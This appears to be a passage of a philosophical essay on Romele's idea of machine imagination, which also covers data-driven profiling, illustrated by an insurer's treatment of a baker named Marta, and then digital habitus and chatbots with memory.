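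In the book he is more specific about interpretation, which he considers very close to imagination. According to Evink, Romele distinguishes three levels, modelled on how philosophers of interpretation have thought about nature. At level zero, machines don't interpret. At level one, people and machines produce an interpretation together. At level two, a machine interprets on its own. In 2019 level two was still mostly in the future. Romele thought that machines could sort things into established categories more efficiently than people, but could not yet recognise patterns as well as people could.

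That limit no longer holds. By 2015, image software had already passed the usual estimate of human accuracy on ImageNet, a test with a thousand kinds of object. This was still sorting into established categories, which Romele granted that machines could do. The use of Sauer's trick is more telling, because the model connected the construction with two distant problems by itself, though nobody had given it a category for "problems where this construction helps".

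Is this level two? Alpöge's work with Claude is level one, since a person and a model produced the proof together. In the October release, the model did much of the interpreting by working out which known ideas mattered for a given problem. But people at OpenAI had selected the problems, which mathematicians had posed, in some cases decades earlier. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. The model found proofs almost autonomously but relied on people to decide what was worth proving.

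### Sharing imagination with software

The philosopher Galit Wellner, whose work on automatic writing Romele cites, thinks that people and algorithms can share imagination. *Artificial Imagination* (2024), an article in the film journal *Cinephile*, summarises Wellner's account, in which modern imagination worked like a picture in perspective, showing the world from a single point of view, and digital media have made it more like a stack of layers. Someone looking for a restaurant may point a phone at a street and see names, ratings and a walking route over the camera image. The software supplies some layers and the person supplies others, such as the memory of a bad meal, and each affects what the other does next.

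Wellner applies this to art, defined as an arrangement of materials that produces a meaning. The algorithm mostly arranges the materials and the person mostly produces the meaning, though Wellner doesn't think the division is clear-cut. In this view, algorithms can count as creative if we accept that the imagination at work is a new kind, which neither the person nor the algorithm has alone.

The account explains well how people work with image generators, but it separates two things that Kant's productive imagination gave experience together, unity and meaning. If the software supplies only the arrangement, calling it creative is generous. If it also supplies some of the meaning, we can't tell how much from the layers alone. *Artificial Imagination* also finds that Wellner leaves questions open, and returns to Kant's schematism to answer them. Computer graphics can represent an object from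 all sides at once, much as the schema of a dog isn't tied to a particular dog or angle. The article therefore treats AI images as an "external homologue" of imagination, a counterpart with a similar structure. This is closer to Romele's analogy than to Wellner's idea of shared imagination.

Susanna Lindberg, a professor of continental philosophy at Leiden, is more sceptical in an article with almost the same title, *AI: Artificial Imagination* (2025). Lindberg argues that generative AI doesn't itself imagine, but that imagination can take place in well-made combinations of people and AI. Lindberg prefers the word "imagination" to "intelligence" for such systems because they work by mimesis, finding and producing likenesses, and their output resembles truth but isn't directed at it. A program that imitates Bach is an example of reproductive mimesis. The virtual gardens of the artists Christa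 Sommerer and Laurent Mignonneau come closer to productive imagination, because their software adapts and grows forms that the artists didn't plan.

Lindberg thinks the software lacks reflective judgement, Kant's term for finding order or beauty where no concept is available. Lindberg's evidence is *Sunspring*, a 2016 short film written by an AI trained on science-fiction screenplays. The result is absurd, and the AI did not detect that it made no sense. Lindberg grants that human imagination also draws on a stock of cultural memories, but says people can step back from their habits and judge the result. An artist who works with AI therefore resembles a curator, who picks from endless material what deserves an audience.

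*Sunspring* is weak evidence about current systems, since language models now write coherent scripts and find errors in their own drafts. Lindberg also says that AI generates its content "blindly", but Kant described imagination the same way, as "a blind though indispensable function of the soul" of which we are seldom conscious. The argument from reflective judgement is better, because it concerns something that Kant added to imagination rather than assumed was part of it.

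Wellner and Lindberg would describe many of the same works as joint products, and both accounts belong at Romele's level one. They disagree about whether the algorithm's share counts as creative. Lindberg's curator is less necessary in mathematics than in art, because a proof checker can reject a failed proof without any sense of beauty. But it can't tell an important theorem from a pointless one, so a person, or a model with something like reflective judgement, still has to choose.

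## What happens to people's own stories when software interprets them

Artists choose to work with image generators, but software also interprets people who never asked it to. These people are the main concern of the article in which Romele introduced emagination. Its manuscript, *Imaginative Machines or the Uselessness of Narrative* (2017), ends with the claim that people's accounts of themselves are losing their force because institutions can consult data instead.

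### Three stages of the web

On the early web of the 1990s, a life story contained only what its owner typed in. If Marta, the nurse who became a baker, had made a home page in those years, she might have written a paragraph about the ward and added a photograph, and the software would have displayed both as she left them. Romele therefore places digital imagination below human imagination at this stage. (One passage of the manuscript has "above", but the introduction has "below", and Evink reports that the book has "lower", which is what the argument requires.)

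Romele thinks the distance shrank almost to zero with social media. Facebook's Year in Review and On This Day, which showed users what they had posted on the same date in earlier years, are examples. Users still supplied the material, and they could compare the result with what they remembered.

That comparison is much harder in the third stage, large-scale data analysis. Companies collect more data about people's behaviour than anyone could remember and search it for patterns that nobody could find unaided. Romele describes this as a promise to give our lives a meaning that we can't perceive ourselves, because we lack both the data and the algorithms. Software surpasses us in both sensibility and understanding, in the Kantian terms he applies to it. He also cites Jenna Burrell, who studies how algorithms affect society, for the point that the results are opaque partly because the models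 weigh more variables at once than people can follow. But a pattern that people can't follow doesn't necessarily tell them more about their lives.

The stages overlap in time. Romele and Rodighiero (2020), in *Digital Habitus or Personalization without Personality*, date the start of the "Data Wars" to 13 April 2007, when Google agreed to buy the advertising company DoubleClick for $3.1 billion. Year in Review came years later. The stages are therefore better understood as three relations between people and software than as three periods. Facebook can show Marta an album of her year while using a profile she never sees to sell advertising.

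### From records to a profile

Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns, two Belgian scholars, describe data analysis in three steps. Organisations first collect data on a massive scale, for purposes such as security or marketing. Software then searches the data for correlations. Finally, the organisations use the correlations to profile people, predicting what someone will do from the group they match. Romele finds the resemblance to Ricoeur's threefold mimesis "astonishing". In both, human action becomes material, the material is arranged, and the arrangement affects what people do next.

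Suppose Marta applies for insurance that would pay her an income if illness closed the bakery. The insurer has records of a million earlier customers, including their shopping and phone use. Its software finds that those who use their phones before four in the morning and often buy painkillers are twice as likely to make a claim (80 in 1,000 instead of 40). Marta matches this profile, so the insurer doubles her premium. In her application, she had explained that she gets up at three because bakers do, that the painkillers are for her father, and that her back has improved since she stopped lifting patients.

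Romele names three differences between data analysis and narrative, and each of them disadvantages Marta. Data lose the context in which they arose, so the record of the painkillers doesn't show who took them. Correlation replaces plot and cause, so nobody at the insurer needs to know why early phone use goes with illness. If the reason is insomnia, it doesn't apply to a baker. Finally, the prediction is about a profile instead of a person, so everyone who matches the profile pays the higher price, including the 920 in 1,000 who will never claim.

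People can still be identified when context is lost. Romele mentions the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that a few ordinary characteristics together often identify one person. An organisation can therefore identify Marta and still misinterpret what she does.

The insurer can reasonably argue that applicants have a motive to describe themselves as healthy, and that an underwriter who believed them all would soon go out of business. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Romele quotes, asks, "Who needs stories if you can get the data?" She expects that judges, doctors and tax collectors may one day tell people that a profile probably predicts their behaviour better than anything they say.

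But Marta's account is evidence too. If she is a baker, the relevant group may be bakers who get up early, and they may make no more claims than average. Statisticians call the problem of choosing the group the reference class problem. More data alone won't solve it, because Marta belongs to an indefinite number of groups. Her explanation, if someone checks it, helps the insurer see which of them matter.

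Romele's three differences also make his three stages harder to defend. To say that digital imagination has overtaken human imagination, he needs a scale that measures both. If that scale is emplotment, a system that ignores plot and cause isn't ahead of Marta. Romele partly concedes this when he calls big data a "limit-case". His claim that big data finds analogies where people see only differences is more convincing. That is closer to Kant's schematism, which brings different things under one concept, than to anything in Ricoeur's theory of narrative.

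### Frank speech without effect

Romele takes his conclusion from the last lectures of Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian of power. In the early 1980s, Foucault discussed parrhesia, an ancient Greek word for speaking frankly at some risk to oneself. He contrasted it with utterances that have a fixed effect, such as a chair declaring a meeting open. The effect of parrhesia is unpredictable, as when a philosopher tells a tyrant the truth.

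Romele extends parrhesia to the stories people tell about themselves, which Foucault did not do. He connects the two through Socrates, who asked people to give an account of themselves and died for his own way of life. Romele argues that in the age of big data people may still give such accounts, but the possibility is "anesthetized". Marta can write the insurer as candid a letter as she likes, but it will not change her premium.

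Other scholars had described digital media using two more of Foucault's ideas, the panopticon and confession. The panopticon is a prison whose inmates never know whether the guard is watching. The anthropologist Tom Boellstorff preferred the comparison with confession because online services encourage people to disclose things. Romele accepts both comparisons but thinks data analysis makes disclosure unnecessary, because an institution that can predict people's choices from their past behaviour doesn't need to ask them.

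Parrhesia is too grand a word for an insurance application, since Marta risks nothing by explaining why she gets up at three. She would come closer to Foucault's meaning if she admitted to a bad back that the insurer didn't know about. Romele's argument is more convincing about the listener, because frank speech requires someone who can be persuaded or angered, and a risk score can't be either.

The argument doesn't depend on the predictions being accurate. Romele points to Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from what people searched for. It was met with enthusiasm at first, but in the winter of 2012–13 it predicted more than twice the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness that the US health authorities reported. Romele grants that it may not matter "at the end of the day" whether digital technologies are imaginative, because people who make decisions trust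 them and hand the decisions over to them either way.

This concession means that his political conclusion holds even if the analogy between software and imagination fails, but it also makes the analogy less important. An insurer using a crude points table from 1970 could ignore Marta's letter just as thoroughly. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people the right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions and the right to express their point of view. But if the human reviewer simply trusts the score, exercising these rights won't change the decision about Marta.

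As evidence that people are giving up, Romele cites a telephone survey of 1,506 Americans that Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper published in 2015. They found resignation, which they defined as believing that an undesirable outcome is inevitable and feeling powerless to stop it. More than half of those surveyed did not want to lose control of their information but believed they already had. This finding contradicted a 2014 Yahoo report, which claimed that Americans were increasingly willing to share data because they saw the benefits.

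The survey supports Romele only in part. Its questions covered what people thought companies could learn about them, but not whether they had stopped explaining themselves to insurers or doctors. The survey also fits his article better than his book, where he calls indifference "the most important affection in the present digital age", according to Evink. Resigned people, unlike indifferent ones, still mind what is happening, so they may support a change in the rules even if they see no point in acting alone. Romele himself wants an institutional remedy, with social and technical conditions that help people gain some distance from what digital systems make of them.

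### Personalisation without personality

The book uses the term "digital habitus" for what digital systems make of people. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used "habitus" for the lasting dispositions that make members of a social group act, judge and even desire alike, without anyone organising them. Habitus also affects the body. In a study of rural France, Bourdieu quotes an old villager who remembered that peasants used to walk with bowed legs and compared their posture to that of a man with a scythe. Romele and Rodighiero argue that digital systems now produce such dispositions by sorting people into types and offering each type what its members are likely to want.

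In *Digital Hermeneutics as Hermeneutics of the Self*, Romele explains what this leaves out by using Ricoeur's distinction between two sides of personal identity, sameness and selfhood. Sameness is character, the settled habits by which others recognise someone. Selfhood shows in keeping one's word even after one's wishes have changed. Marta's purchases of flour and her early mornings belong to sameness. If she promised her father that she would go on baking from his recipes, she shows selfhood by doing so in a year when she would rather sell the shop. For Ricoeur, narrative identity holds the two together. Bourdieu considered selfhood an illusion, and Romele thinks digital systems work as if Bourdieu were right. In the 2022 overview, Romele calls the result an "anti-hermeneutics" of the subject.

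"Personalisation without personality" describes how a service can fit someone closely without reflecting who they are. Personality here is used in Simondon's sense, to mean the coherence and style of an individual life. Recommendation software separates a listener's tastes and groups them with other people's. In *Digital Habitus* (2024), Romele gives the example of his own mornings, when Spotify plays him new songs so similar to what he already enjoys that he hardly notices them, and he doesn't notice when others replace them.

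Romele and Rodighiero's main example is the dating app Tinder. It used to give each user a desirability score, named after chess's Elo ratings, that depended partly on who had liked their profile. It then tended to show people others with similar scores. On this account, the app led people to desire those they could get, as Bourdieu's habitus does. Tinder has since said it no longer relies on the score, but Romele and Rodighiero think the app still brings together socially similar people.

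To support the general claim, Romele and Rodighiero compared three kinds of picture. The first was a chart from Bourdieu's *Distinction*, which places tastes, such as Ravel's Concerto for the Left Hand, on a plane with no lines between them. The second was a network diagram, from a laboratory founded by the sociologist Bruno Latour, that linked authors, institutions, keywords and articles from research on self-organisation between 2006 and 2010. The third came from t-SNE and UMAP, two machine-learning methods that turn data with many variables into a flat map. These maps also show clusters of unconnected dots, and Romele and Rodighiero conclude that digital systems today are closer to Bourdieu, who sorted people into groups, than to Latour, who followed the connections between individuals.

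The resemblance between the machine-learning maps and Bourdieu's chart is partly superficial. Romele and Rodighiero say that lines would make the maps unreadable, but UMAP begins by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart, much as network software does. They also argue that directions such as up and down have no meaning in network diagrams. This is also true of t-SNE and UMAP, whereas the axes of Bourdieu's chart stand for kinds of capital. Tinder is better evidence than the pictures because its sorting determined whom people met.

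Neither the pictures nor Tinder's score can show that people come to see themselves as types. Romele writes only that one might "reasonably suppose" that repeated contact with these systems affects how people understand themselves. When a reviewer objected that television had already done this, he agreed but answered that algorithms form people's habits in finer detail. He also allows that the effect may be benign, since someone who learns from a playlist how predictable they are may better understand which parts of their life are more than habit.

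### From machines that imagine to images of machines

If trust in machines matters more than their accuracy, that trust needs explaining, and Romele's recent work turns to this question. His chapter "Emaginary; or Why the Essence of (Digital) Technology is by No Means Entirely Technological" appears in *The Philosophy of Imagination* (2024), edited by Wellner, Geoffrey Dierckxsens and Marco Arienti. The subtitle adapts Martin Heidegger's statement that the essence of technology "is by no means anything technological". By adding "entirely", Romele allows that the essence is partly technological. In social theory, an imaginary is a stock of images, hopes and fears that many people share, and "emaginary" suggests such a stock for digital technology.

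Romele makes a similar argument in *Digital Habitus*, where he discusses the pictures that accompany news about AI, such as white androgynous robots and brains that are half flesh and half circuit. He finds it ironic that algorithms choose these pictures for him. He calls them "screen images" because someone can look at hundreds of them without better understanding what happens in a laboratory. He also calls them "anesthetics" because he thinks they numb public debate. In 2017, he had used almost the same word to describe the effect of data analysis on frank speech.

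Romele compares the power of AI to that of a sacrament, which medieval theologians explained in two ways. Some thought it worked like a healing herb, through its own properties, while others thought it worked like a judge's sentence, because people recognise its authority. Romele says that AI works in both ways at once, and that each strengthens the other. A score decides Marta's premium partly because it predicts claims and partly because the insurer's staff accept it.

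Words can have this authority as well as pictures. In *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology*, Romele (2024) reports an analysis of how eight newspapers in four European countries used the phrase "AI ethics". Institutions used it to call for norms, academics used it to criticise, and businesses used it to present ethics as a problem with technical solutions. Romele concludes that the phrase is vague enough for each group to use it for its own ends. The analysis is good evidence about public language, but weaker evidence of why an underwriter trusts a score, which may have more to do with last year's profits than with pictures of white robots.

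### Chatbots that ask for the story

Chatbots seem to be evidence against the claim that narrative is useless. Suppose Marta tells a chatbot about the ward, the flood and her father's recipes, and asks whether she was right to leave nursing. All three of Romele's differences become smaller. She supplies the context herself, and the reply can link events by causes and reasons, as a narrator would. The reply also concerns her own situation, although the model learned to write it from other people's texts.

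Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational hermeneutics*, call generative AI systems "context machines", which have to deal with meanings that depend on the situation and with interpretations that can be equally valid or can conflict. This view is nearly the reverse of Romele's complaint that data lose their context. They propose that developers test the systems repeatedly and together with people, and measure the cultural context as well as the output. They discuss what a chatbot has to do, but don't establish how well a particular one would understand Marta.

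Romele could reply that a system can answer a story and still treat it as data. He wrote that algorithmic machines handle what people say as "mere symptoms" of tastes, behaviour and preferences. He had earlier online services in mind, but the description also fits some chatbots. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. If Marta discussed her change of career with that assistant, another program would record an interest in ovens.

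Romele's prediction about disclosure has fared worse. In 2017, he thought data analysis would make confession unnecessary, yet people now confide in chatbots at length. A note in the same article fits this development better than the main text. In it, he cites Franck Cormerais and Amar Lakel, who distinguish confession to God (as in Augustine) and to other people (as in Rousseau) from a new kind, confession to a machine, which they think makes self-understanding impossible.

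That claim seems too strong. Ricoeur held that people come to know themselves through stories, including the stories others tell about them. If a friend points out that Marta was already looking at ovens before the flood, she may see her decision differently. A chatbot could point out the same thing, and she could disagree with either of them.

The theory of digital habitus suggests a more specific danger, that a chatbot could turn a profile into a narrative by giving the same story of a late vocation to everyone who changes career at forty. Memory could make this worse. In April 2025, OpenAI began to let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. A chatbot that has stored Marta as the nurse who found her calling may keep responding to her as that person after she has begun to doubt the story. But it could also remind her of a detail that the tidy version leaves out.

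Researchers could test these possibilities against each other by randomly assigning people to a chatbot with or without memory for several months, and asking them to write their life stories before and after. If Romele is right, the stories in the memory group should become more alike, or closer to the summaries the chatbot keeps. Measuring how often people use chatbots, or how much they enjoy them, wouldn't settle the question.

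Confiding in a chatbot carries little risk unless somebody else reads the conversation, so it isn't parrhesia. It also doesn't change the premium. But language models could matter if the insurer used them. A system that searched only for correlations couldn't use Marta's letter. A language model can read it, recognize that bakers get up at three, and suggest comparing her with other bakers. The insurer would still have to let that comparison affect the price.
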